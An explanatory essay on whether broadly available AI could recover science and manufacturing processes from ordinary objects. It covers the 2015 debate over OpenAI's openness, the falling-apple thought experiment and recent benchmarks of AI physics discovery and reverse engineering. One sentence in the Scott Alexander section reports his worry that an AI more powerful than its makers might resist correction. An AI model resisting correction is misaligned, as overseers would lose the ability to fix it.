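# Broad access to AI that could work out advanced science from ordinary objects, and its social consequences

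## What is the claim about general AI in everyone's hands?

A general-purpose AI can handle many kinds of task. For example, someone can photograph a kettle that no longer switches itself off, ask the AI what has failed, and then have it write a letter of complaint to the shop. The claim about general AI in everyone's hands is that a capable enough system could examine the same kettle and work out the physics of the thermostat, the metallurgy of the strip inside it, and how the factory made both. It could then write the software and direct the machines to produce something better. With broad access, meaning that nearly everyone could use such a system cheaply and without special permission, people would hold powers that today belong to trained experts and well-funded institutions.

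Some people hope for this outcome and others expect it to end in catastrophe, but both groups share most of the same reasoning. No single founding paper seems to set out the whole argument. The version below is a reconstruction from essays, interviews, emails and a research agenda, and few of their writers would accept every part of it.

1. Objects carry traces of the principles and processes that produced them, and a sufficiently general AI could recover those principles and processes by examining the objects.
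2. The same AI could turn knowledge into results, by writing code and by directing robots or laboratories.
3. This AI will become cheap, and most people will have it.

The conclusion is that training, institutions and secrecy will stop limiting who can do advanced science.

### Where the premises come from

The most vivid version of Premise 1 comes from fiction. In *That Alien Message*, a story by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that also contains a much-quoted passage about a falling apple, humanity receives a message at one bit per second. After about five hours, people notice that the message has roughly begun to repeat, and they start to use small differences between groups of bits to argue about what sort of picture it might be. The story illustrates how much a patient reasoner might learn from very little data, but it is not evidence that any machine can do so.

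The story also leaves out tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and never fully write down. This is an obstacle to reverse engineering, or working out from a finished product how it works and how it was made. A baker knows by touch when dough has been kneaded enough, and nobody can learn that feel from the recipe or the finished loaf. If much of manufacturing and laboratory work is like kneading, someone could analyze a product perfectly and still be unable to make it.

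The clearest statements for premise 2 come from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and so has a commercial stake in the matter. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a virtual biologist that designs experiments and gets them done, either by controlling lab robots or by instructing people as a professor instructs graduate students. He rejected the common picture of AI as an aid to data analysis. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his second essay on the subject, from January 2026, repeats his definition of "powerful AI" as a system that outdoes Nobel laureates in most relevant fields and works alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He thought such a system might be one or two years away, or considerably further.

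Amodei also describes the limits of the premise. In the 2024 essay he asks which other factors become scarce once intelligence is plentiful. His example is an air force that has run out of planes, which gains nothing by hiring more pilots. The planes stand for complements, the things a result needs besides intelligence, such as materials, machines, data, money or legal permission. Cell cultures can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human studies often take years. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, but he is very sceptical of 100 years in one, because researchers have to repeat experiments some minimum number of times to learn what nobody can deduce.

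That last remark counts against the strong form of premise 1. If some facts come only from experiment, then looking at an object, however cleverly, will not reveal them. But Amodei also gives an example in which he thinks the missing ingredient was insight. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could serve as a general tool for editing genes. Some discoveries may need new experiments and others new insight, so the premise needs testing case by case.

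Premise 3 depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts in training and that determine how the model responds. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and lets people use the model over the internet, so it can later withdraw access. When a model is open-weight, anyone can copy, alter and keep the file, and nobody can recall those copies.

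AI can be cheap and widely used without open weights. OpenAI (2024) reported that hundreds of millions of people used the free version of its chatbot, ChatGPT, every day, though its strongest models were closed. But the company could still refuse a request or block a user, so this access depends on the provider's continued permission. Open weights remove the need for permission, and some of the people most opposed to that prospect think it is likely. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the capacity to halt frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. They expect that developers will probably release highly capable models openly if governments regulate only lightly.

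Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow without a fourth, usually unstated, premise that the other things needed to use the AI's knowledge are as easy to get as the AI. A person with perfect instructions for making a computer chip still lacks the factory. People would also differ in how much AI they could run. Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The data centre's owner can run millions of copies at once and have them work together, while a member of the public may be able to afford only a handful. Everyone could then have the technology but gain very unequal power from it.

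The conclusion is also about a change in what people can do. This change can be measured as uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. If a tenant fixes a dripping tap in twenty minutes with an AI's advice and would have needed thirty with a video, the uplift is the ten minutes saved. Likewise, an AI that recites dangerous facts already available in a library may provide little uplift.

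### The 2015 dispute over open AI

People already disagreed about how to respond to the conclusion when OpenAI began as a non-profit research laboratory in December 2015. They disagreed because knowledge is often dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, as a lock-picking course can help both locksmiths and burglars. OpenAI (2015) announced that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

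The reasoning behind this goes back to May 2015, when Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, his future co-chair at OpenAI, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would build general AI and use it for individual empowerment, the version of the future that seemed safest to him. Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails made public largely through a court case between the two men.

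If AI is coming anyway, the choice is between a few holders and many, and Musk and Altman had serious reasons to prefer many. A single very powerful system is dangerous if its owner is bad, and a good owner does not remove the danger. In *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (2016), Musk told Altman that a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency could steal the system, so nobody would know who was going to control it. He called wide distribution the best of the available alternatives, which is a weaker claim than calling it safe.

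The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether an open laboratory would also arm a Dr. Evil. Altman answered, in a passage reproduced by the electronics magazine Elektor, that most humans are good and their collective force contains the bad ones, and that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor in the same way. Musk said that the best defence against misuse is to give AI to as many people as possible (quoted in Greenspun, 2023, *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, made one condition of this argument explicit in March 2016, when he wrote that many agents could keep a bad one in check if they had about the same capabilities. The balance also requires that defending be roughly as easy as attacking, and the founders offered little support for this beyond an analogy with human society.

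Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander replied with *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex. He imagined a group in the 1920s who feared that one nation would monopolise the atomic bomb. They found a bomb that anyone could build from the engine parts of a Model T Ford, though a small error in assembly would destroy the hemisphere, and they mailed the instructions to every household. Within a week both hemispheres were destroyed. The parable assumes its conclusion, because it stipulates a device that any amateur can build and that kills everyone in the hemisphere if the builder is careless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed a similar idea in his "vulnerable world hypothesis".

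Alexander's argument is better than his parable. He pictured a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first and is faster because he skips the testing. Dr. Good might stay ahead if the best researchers joined him, but if he publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on. Openness therefore risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

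This risk seemed grave to Alexander for two further reasons. The first was a possible "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from feeble to superhuman within weeks or months. He noted that evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but that getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. If AI advanced like that, a balance among many owners would have no time to form. The second was that people might be unable to control such an AI. When a map program directs drivers over a cliff, its maker patches it, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist the patch. Alexander even said he would welcome a Dr. Evil who could make a superhuman AI do as he wished, because he did not expect anyone to be able to control one.

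He also doubted that concentration was so terrible, because Microsoft once dominated computing and then lost ground to rivals, governments break up monopolies, and software costs almost nothing to copy. The last reason is in tension with the rest of his case. If copying is that cheap, powerful AI may spread whether or not a laboratory chooses openness, which would support premise 3, the premise he criticizes.

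The two sides disagreed less about principle than about how fast AI would progress and how easy it would be to control. The Slate Star Codex essay grants that openness makes most sense where progress is slow and AIs are easy to control. OpenAI's founders had never planned to release everything. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. The public announcement may have carried a similar limit. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced it the same day with the words "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase a day later. The word "safely" is missing from the text now on OpenAI's site and from Alexander's quotation from that first week, so it is unclear when or why the wording changed.

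On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem, according to the court record in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Musk forwarded the message to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, who answered within the hour. Sutskever agreed with Alexander that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything helps an unscrupulous builder with a lot of hardware. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He took the "open" in OpenAI's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, not that OpenAI had to share the science, and Musk replied "Yup".

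When OpenAI defended itself against Musk's lawsuit in 2024, it quoted this email as proof that he had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing the most advanced AI. The email is good evidence of that. But the quotation in the body of the company's post ends before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Given that remark, it is unclear how much of OpenAI's early openness was conviction and how much was a way to hire.

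Sutskever's distinction matters beyond the lawsuit because "AI for everyone" can mean several things. In its founding announcement, OpenAI spoke of distributing AI itself, but on an early, undated mission page it promised to distribute the benefits of general AI widely. If everyone received the medicines that an AI discovers but not everyone could do advanced science, Premise 3 would be false, and the hopes and fears that rest on it would need restating.

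Events since have not settled whether Alexander and the founders were arguing about a world of slow or fast AI progress. Amodei describes a decade of smooth improvement, which supports the slow view. But he also wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its successors without human help, which would support the fast view.

Alexander worried mainly about AI that nobody controls, which would give no one new powers. The newer worry is about what people could do with AI that obeys them. Amodei compares such AI to a nation of mercenaries whom terrorists might hire, and an abstract of Amodei's essay refers to the "catastrophic democratization" of biological and cyber weapons. Barnett and Scher dispute the founders' balance-of-power argument on the grounds that some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to use in an attack than to defend against.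 If they are right, it doesn't help much that most people are good, because a few attackers could do more damage than everyone else could prevent. But Altman's answer to Levy mostly holds if defence can keep pace.

### What would test the argument

Premise 1 raises two separate questions: how much science anyone, human or machine, can infer by observing an object, and whether an AI can work out how a manufacturer made it. Premise 2 can be tested by measuring uplift, which is how much more people without training can do with today's AI than without it. Premise 3 depends on how quickly a frontier capability reaches everyone and on who decides who may use the strongest systems. The 2026 dispute over open-weight models reopened the question of who decides.

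Even if every premise holds, the conclusion raises further questions. The choice between Altman's lesson and his critics' depends on whether wider access makes catastrophe more likely. Who would gain and who would be left out depends on the unstated fourth premise, about complements. And if premise 3 comes true for a dangerous capability, nobody can recall it, and the practical question is what anyone can still do.

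## How much science can be inferred by observing an object?

The boldest version of premise 1, that an AI could recover the science behind an object by examining it, is in Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). Yudkowsky describes a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, watching a falling apple through a webcam. He wrote that it would have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, by the third frame. He added that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw how a blade of grass bends.

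Yudkowsky had two reasons for thinking so. Bernhard Riemann worked out his geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had any use for it, so a mind that had explored enough mathematics would already have the main ingredient of the theory. Yudkowsky also thought that people waste nearly all the information that reaches their eyes. He accepts that one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But twenty answers that each halve the possibilities can single out one in a million, and each picture in the story carries about 4.2 million bits.

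A reasoner at this limit would use Solomonoff induction. It would consider every hypothesis that a computer program can express, give shorter programs a higher starting probability, and update the probabilities with each new bit. The procedure needs unlimited computing power, so no real machine could run it. Yudkowsky uses it as an upper limit to show how far short of it human science falls. His fictional scientists get ten years to study each picture. Two theories remain after the first picture, the opening bits of the second count heavily against one of them, and the third shows accelerations that force a major revision of the equations. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

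Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is weaker than its reputation suggests. He calls general relativity "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", though still one under direct consideration. (In Newton's older theory, masses pull on each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance.) On this weaker reading, the superintelligence has thought of the right answer but doesn't necessarily have good reason to believe it, as a stronger reading would imply.

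### What three frames contain

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, attacked the stronger reading in 2023, because he thought most commenters understood the passage that way. A monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations, he pointed out, without having deduced anything. He wanted to know whether the frames would give the superintelligence knowledge that it could use.

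Suppose that in three successive frames the apple is 0, 5 and 20 pixels below its starting point. If x₀, x₁ and x₂ are the positions and t is the time between frames, the acceleration is (x₂ − 2x₁ + x₀)/t², which is 10 pixels per frame per frame. But a parabola will pass through any three such points, so three frames cannot show that the acceleration is constant. The fourth frame is the first test of this, because the apple will be 45 pixels down if the acceleration is constant. The superintelligence also has no ruler, so it can't tell how many metres a pixel covers.

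More video helps less and less. Titotal asks what frame 21 would reveal that the first 20 had not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the answer. For two theories A and B and some data D, its odds form is:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The left side is the odds of A against B after seeing the data. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each theory made the data. Suppose the superintelligence initially considers Newton's theory ten times as probable as Einstein's. For an apple near the ground, both theories predict the same positions to within far less than a pixel, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at ten to one, even after a thousand more frames.

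The frames still let the superintelligence rule out the theory that apples fall at constant speed, because the third frame would then have shown this apple at 10 pixels and not 20. Ruling it out makes Newton's theory and Einstein's more probable, but doesn't favor either over the other. Philosophers call two theories observationally equivalent when no observation can separate them. Newton's and Einstein's theories are not equivalent in general, because astronomers can tell them apart by a slight drift in Mercury's orbit and by the bending of starlight near the Sun, but webcam frames of a falling apple can't effectively distinguish them.

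Even Newton's theory has rivals that fit the video. titotal suggests that the camera could be aboard a spaceship that is speeding up, the ground could exert a constant force on everything above it, or objects could be responding to some unseen property like electric charge. Even if masses do attract each other, the video can't show whether the force weakens with the square or the cube of the distance, because the apple's distance from the Earth's centre hardly changes as it falls. The spaceship explanation works because acceleration mimics gravity. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that Einstein called this insight his happiest thought and started from it in developing general relativity.

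### Two apples and a lead ball

The gravitational pull between two apples is far too weak for a webcam video to show them drifting together. If two 0.1 kg apples are half a metre apart, Newton's law gives a pull between them of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which accelerates each apple by about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds, each would move about 1.3 billionths of a metre. If the webcam spreads 2,000 pixels across a scene one metre wide, a single pixel covers nearly 400,000 times that distance. Falling apples would move even less towards each other, because they would leave the frame in well under one second.

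Titotal used the same example but got an acceleration more than ten times too small, and he said the apples would take five days to collide when the answer is a little over one day. Neither figure follows from his own inputs. These errors don't affect his argument, because a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons by his estimate, some seven billion times the pull of the other apple. The two apples may also disturb the air and so nudge each other together. A mind that doesn't know what wind is couldn't separate that effect from gravity, however much footage it had.

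Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two ordinary objects in the 1790s, but he had to build equipment to do it. titotal describes a ball of about 160 kg, a rod that twisted visibly under a very slight force, and an enclosure to keep out draughts that could also have moved the rod. Replacing one of the apples with such a ball would make the pull 1,600 times stronger at the same distance. The equipment revealed an effect that careful observation alone would never have shown. titotal concludes that an AI could get through the history of physics much faster than people did but could not skip the experiments.

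### The case for the defence

Some readers of the exchange still side with Yudkowsky, and one of their arguments is that general relativity may be a simple theory. Einstein's equations are very hard to solve but short to write down, and Solomonoff induction favors short descriptions. A mind familiar with curved geometry might consider Einstein's theory at least as simple as Newton's. That may be true, but it concerns the odds between the theories before any observation, and seeing the apple doesn't change those odds. General relativity also looks natural mainly to someone who already knows about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, and three frames of an apple show neither.

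Other defenders point out that a photograph of an apple records more than the apple. The lens leaves coloured fringes, the shading shows where the light comes from, and sunlight has a characteristic mix of colours. A very patient mind might therefore work out the physics of light first and reach relativity from there, much as physicists did. This route is better than the one through gravity, but an ordinary webcam rules out most of it because it records only three numbers (red, green and blue) for the light at each point, far too few to reconstruct the spectrum. The mind would also have to work out that the file is a picture, since the same string of numbers could be readings from an engine.

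titotal also played a trick on his readers. He had asked them to study one picture of an apple and one of some grass and to think how a superintelligence might derive general relativity from them. Both pictures were computer renderings, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Any mind that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have deduced it from a world where it wasn't true.

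Both sides accept the rule, stated in *That Alien Message*, that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation across the probable worlds. They disagree about whether an apple's pixels correlate with the curvature of space in any way that Newton's theory would not also produce. By the arithmetic above, they don't to any useful degree. That leaves the weaker reading, in which a powerful enough mind could well have general relativity on its list, but because it was good at mathematics. The apple would have contributed almost nothing. Even in the story, people work out the aliens' biology only after they get onto the aliens' internet and read the results of their experiments.

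### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Researchers have tried a version of the apple test on real AI, using planetary orbits instead of an apple. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Newton later explained these ellipses by gravity, the same force that makes apples fall. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also discover gravity.

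Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. They then showed it a small sample of the true forces on the planets and trained it to estimate the rest. If the network had been using Newton's law to predict the positions, it should have estimated the forces well, but its estimates were poor. When the researchers used software to search for a formula that matched the estimates, they got a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. One formula made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and did not include distance. As a check, they ran the same search on estimates from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law all five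 times.

The network had not been trained on physics texts, so Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading chatbot models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 observations of a planet's path, ten of them labelled with the size of the force, and had to fill in the missing values without being told that they were forces. Most of the results were poor here too. All three models could have recited Newton's law on request, but they did not recognise a case of it. The test covered only five solar systems and newer models have replaced all three, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

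*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the first network's failure to design choices and changed three of them on a simplified version of the task. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training, symbols for neighbouring places were no more related than symbols for distant ones. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead. Small errors then built up from one prediction to the next, so they added noise to the training data to teach the network to recover from its own mistakes. With both changes, the network predicted well but still didn't find Newton's force. It had instead learned a description like Kepler's, with internal values that tracked the shape of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly.

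The third change shortened the network's memory. When Liu and colleagues gave it only the planet's last two positions instead of the last hundred, its internal values tracked the gravitational force almost perfectly. Two positions were too few to fit an ellipse, so the network had to calculate the force acting on the planet at that moment.

This supports the idea that a general-purpose network can get from data to Newton's laws, but only with a lot of help. Liu and colleagues gave the network a memory of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only the present and previous positions to predict the next. They found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it, and they acknowledge that the network does not write out any law. The version with the long memory predicted better, so training that rewards prediction alone would favour the ellipses. Stephen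 Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that there is no "model-less model". Every network's design builds in assumptions about how the data will continue, and when the data fit several theories equally well, those assumptions determine which one the network learns.

### When the AI chooses the experiments

All these networks only observed. An experimenter has an advantage because they can look for a situation in which the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule isn't 1, so that the result favors one hypothesis over another.

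GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, did this in a simulated room in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026). A red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. This fitted two theories: the balls swap colours, or each ball flips between red and blue whatever the other ball's colour. The model then threw two red balls at each other. Both stayed red, which fits swapping, since flipping would have turned them both blue.

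Several research groups now test AI systems this way in worlds whose physics differs from ours, so that the systems can't rely on memorised textbooks. NewtonBench has 324 tasks in which an AI agent, a model that acts over many steps, queries a simulator to find an altered version of a known law. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models got about 30% of NewtonBench's complex tasks right, and about half as many when the measurements were slightly noisy. The paper also criticises NewtonBench for giving away too much, because each altered law keeps the general form of the original.

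The paper's own 22 worlds have stranger physics. Gravity may fade out at short range, forces may reverse periodically, or there may be invisible particles. The agent can release test particles anywhere and receives slightly noisy records of their paths. It must then submit a program that predicts new paths and an explanation in words. It passes if the prediction error is below 10% and a separate AI model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 against an expert's marking guide. Of eleven models tested, the strongest passed only about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed where something was hidden, such as an unseen kind of particle or an extra dimension. The falling apple poses a similar problem, because the Earth's mass, which matters most, is almost entirely out of sight.

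Wiemann and colleagues also found that a model can predict well without understanding well, as happened with the orbits. The model with the smallest prediction errors did not give the best explanations, and extra rounds of experiments helped it less. Open-weight models did much worse than closed ones, and they performed about as well with random experiments as with ones they designed themselves. If the gap between open and closed models lasts, the models anyone can download will be the weakest at what premise 1 requires.

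In both of these tests, the agent knows there is a law to find. Yang and colleagues removed that hint. They told twelve models only to explore 15 simulated rooms of balls and boxes, and did not mention that one law of physics was different in 14 of the rooms. To count as a discovery, a report had to state the altered law correctly and support it with recorded experiments. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its runs, and the other eleven never did.

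The models failed in different ways. In one room a steady force pushed the red ball north, but any push or throw switched the force off for a while. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving without a visible cause, dropped its planned test and investigated. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's reports were well supported, but only 19% got the whole law right, and it made full discoveries in 16.7% of runs. In the one room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of all reports for announcing a false anomaly or giving an unsupported explanation. One model pushed a ball that was already rolling and then decided that a grey floor tile was slippery.

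Yang and colleagues then varied the conditions for GPT-6 Astra alone:

| Condition | Runs with a discovery |
|---|---|
| Free exploration, able to build tools | 16.7% |
| Same, but told to find a law and given a clue | 28.6% |
| Free exploration, unable to build tools | 4.8% |

Access to tools mattered most. In a separate comparison, allowing five times as many turns made no improvement, because the model stopped after about 40 turns whatever the limit. The percentages are based on small numbers, as 16.7% is 7 runs out of 42 and 28.6% is 12. The results may also be biased, because GPT-6 Astra itself reviewed the tools that every model tried to build, and the judge that marked the reports, GPT-6.1 Sol, seems to come from the same company.

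Still, these results suggest that current AI cannot work out the laws of nature from whatever it sees. Even the best agents usually failed, though they could experiment freely in worlds far simpler than a kitchen. However, only the newest flagship model scored above zero in the simulated rooms, so the ability may be emerging, and the scores should not be treated as a ceiling.

### Knowing the rules is not knowing the outcome

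An AI that recovered every law behind an object would still not know everything the object can do. Rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example of a very simple program, fills in a grid of black and white cells row by row. The colour of each cell depends on just three cells in the row above. Yet much of the pattern looks random, and nobody knows a general way to find the millionth row without working through the rows before it.

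Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, meaning that no shortcut gives a process's outcome with much less work than running it step by step. To show what this means for AI, he trained a small neural network on 32 million examples of a similar program. The network predicted the simple parts of the patterns well but was at best vaguely right about the complicated parts. He considers the obstacle permanent and answers the question in his title with "inevitably and firmly no".

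That answer is too strong here. It rests partly on Wolfram's own principle that nearly all complicated processes are equally sophisticated as computations, which is an unproven conjecture. He also grants that every irreducible process has pockets of behavior that can be predicted with shortcuts, and much of science and technology was built on these. An AI could still run an irreducible process on a computer if it knew the rules and starting conditions well enough, but it would have to work through the steps without a shortcut. How a new drug will act in a particular body may depend on so many interacting steps that the most practical way to find out is to give someone the drug. This agrees with Amodei's estimate that the need for experiments will limit even a very capable AI.

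### Recognising instead of deducing

Real AI models are trained on a large part of what scientists have published, including the results of Cavendish's experiment. A model shown a falling apple doesn't need to infer gravity, because it can recognise a textbook case. Nobody is building the superintelligence in the apple story, which starts with no knowledge and has to work out physics from a webcam.

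Training on earlier measurements makes observation far more useful to a model than the Bayesian argument suggests. Two theories may fit an apple equally well but have very different odds given measurements of Mercury's orbit, and a model trained on those measurements starts with those odds. Test scores show the difference this prior knowledge makes. Wiemann and colleagues note that on GPQA, a set of 448 very hard questions about established science, people with doctorates in the relevant field get 65 to 74% right and the best models get over 90%. In the unfamiliar worlds these researchers created, the best models passed about half the tests.

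Background knowledge can also mislead when it doesn't match the world. Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis of AI agents' written reasoning in eight scientific fields, which found that the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only 26%. *SciGame* (2026) pairs real laws with altered ones to test whether agents follow evidence that contradicts what they have learned. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a world in which a steady push produces a steady speed instead of an acceleration. The model must find the rule from twelve plain observations without using words such as "mass", "velocity" or "friction", so it can't rely on memorised vocabulary.

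Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are built in a way that prevents them from doing more than recognition. Einstein had almost no anomalous data to work from when he developed general relativity. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and astronomers explained its one known failure, Mercury's orbit, by supposing an undiscovered planet existed. An AI that only looked for patterns in the data would have had no reason to replace Newton's theory, and might also have assumed there was another planet. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions, but couldn't have invented those assumptions.

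Zahavy's history is more convincing than his conclusion. The history supports titotal, because if observation didn't force general relativity on physicists who had telescopes, three frames of an apple certainly won't. But it also partly supports Yudkowsky, since it shows that a mind with plenty of background knowledge can reach the right theory when hardly any data require it. Whether language models can do this is an open question. GPT-6 Astra noticed a ball that moved for no visible reason and found the cause, which is at least a small instance of the leap that Zahavy says language models can't make.

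Premise 1 therefore holds only in a narrower form than the argument states. An AI that examines a kettle can probably name the physics that makes it work, because people have already discovered that physics and written it down. If the physics is undiscovered, looking at the kettle won't be enough, and the AI will need to run experiments with suitable equipment. Recognising the physics also won't show the AI how the factory made the kettle, since that is a matter of the kettle's particular history rather than the laws of nature.

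## Can an AI work out how a manufactured thing was made?

Someone who takes a kettle apart might want to know what its thermostat does, what it is made of, or how the factory made it. Its function is the easiest to find out, because they can boil water, watch the metal strip bend and the switch click off, and repeat the test. Finding out what the strip is made of takes instruments and usually means cutting it up. Working out how the factory made it is harder still, because the process was over before the kettle reached the shop and only traces of it remain in the metal. Different processes can also leave the same traces.

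Steel is a good example. To make an axle, a factory heats the steel and cools it fast, which hardens it but leaves it brittle. It then tempers the axle, or reheats it more gently, to make it tougher. In the 1940s two metallurgists, Hollomon and Jaffe, found that the hardness after tempering depends roughly on one number that combines temperature and time:

P = T × (20 + log₁₀ t)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and t is the time in hours. One hour at 600 °C gives a P of about 17,460, and so do ten hours at about 558 °C. An AI could not tell from the hardness which treatment the factory had used, just as it could not tell Newton's theory from Einstein's by watching an apple fall. Other traces would help only if they differed between the two treatments.

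If several processes can produce the same axle, it may be impossible to work out which one was used. But this also makes the axle easier to copy, because a copier needs to find only one process that works, though that can still be difficult.

### A battery on the bench

Suppose the object is a phone's lithium-ion battery. An X-ray scanner shows how its layers fit together without opening it. To learn more, an analyst has to open the battery in a sealed box of argon, because some of the contents react with moist air. An electron microscope then shows the thickness of the layers and the size of the particles in them. A spectrometer measures the proportions of nickel, cobalt and other elements, and a chromatograph separates the ingredients of the liquid electrolyte. A university materials department owns most of this equipment, but almost no household owns any of it.

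AI can help most with interpreting the measurements. One of the most useful is powder X-ray diffraction, in which the analyst shines X-rays of a single wavelength through a powdered sample. Evenly spaced layers of atoms reflect the rays strongly only at certain angles, which follow Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

The wavelength is λ, the distance between layers is d, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The positions of the peaks give the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on where the atoms sit inside it. Calculating the pattern from a known crystal is routine, but working out the crystal from its pattern is hard. The detector records how strong the waves are but not how their crests line up, and in a powder many of the peaks overlap.

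AI does fairly well on clean, simulated patterns. *XRDiff* (2026) reports the correct structure at the first attempt in 59.0% of cases on one dataset and 71.1% on another. Real measurements are noisier. An earlier model, Crystalyze, matched about 8% of real mineral patterns with one attempt and 41.8% with 64, according to *Learning Lattice Parameters from Powder X-Ray Diffraction Data Using Invariants* (2026). *PXRD-Bench* (2026) reports a big improvement from a newer model, Bragglite, which gets 44.2% right at the first attempt on patterns from the same mineral collection. Its first guess is still wrong more often than right, even though it is given the elements present.

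Many attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the right one. *XDXD* (2025) describes doing this by simulating the diffraction pattern each proposed structure would give and comparing it with the measured one. The method's success rate fell as the number of atoms in the repeating unit rose. *PXRD-Bench* found that even mixtures of two crystalline materials remain difficult, and a battery electrode is always a mixture. *Ab-initio Crystal Structure Determination from Powder X-Ray Diffraction* (2026) suggests that current models may be picking up superficial correlations in their training data rather than the physics of diffraction.

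These scores probably understate how well an AI would do with a phone battery. Manufacturers mostly use known materials, so an analyst can search a reference database for the pattern before asking an AI to solve it from scratch.

Even a complete list of a battery's materials leaves out much of how it was made. It doesn't give the temperature used to fire the electrode powder, the order in which the ingredients were mixed, or how fast the coating dried. Before selling a battery, the factory charges it slowly for the first time, and some additives in the liquid react to form a protective film. An analyst may find the film but very little of the additives. The battery also carries no sign of the recipes that failed, which would be useful to a rival. An AI can suggest plausible temperatures from published research, but somebody has to make batteries and charge them hundreds of times to find out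 whether the suggestions work.

### From a scan to a design

A part's shape is easier to get than its chemistry, since a scanner can record the shape to a fraction of a millimetre. Turning the scan into a design an engineer can edit is harder. Researchers usually score an AI's attempt by intersection over union, which is the volume the copy and the original share divided by the total volume they cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1.

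The score can be misleading. A twelve-sided bar that just fits inside a round axle scores about 0.95 but would be useless in a bearing. *CADENA* (2026) makes this criticism of the whole field, because a program can build a shape from the wrong elements and still score well. Scores are also lower on harder parts. *CADMAGEDDON* (2026) cites an earlier system that averaged 0.766 and 0.721 on two collections of parts, which its developers took to mean that it reproduced the bulk but missed the surface detail. Those averages exclude parts with undefined scores, whereas *Ortho2CAD* (2026) gives a zero to any output that won't run.

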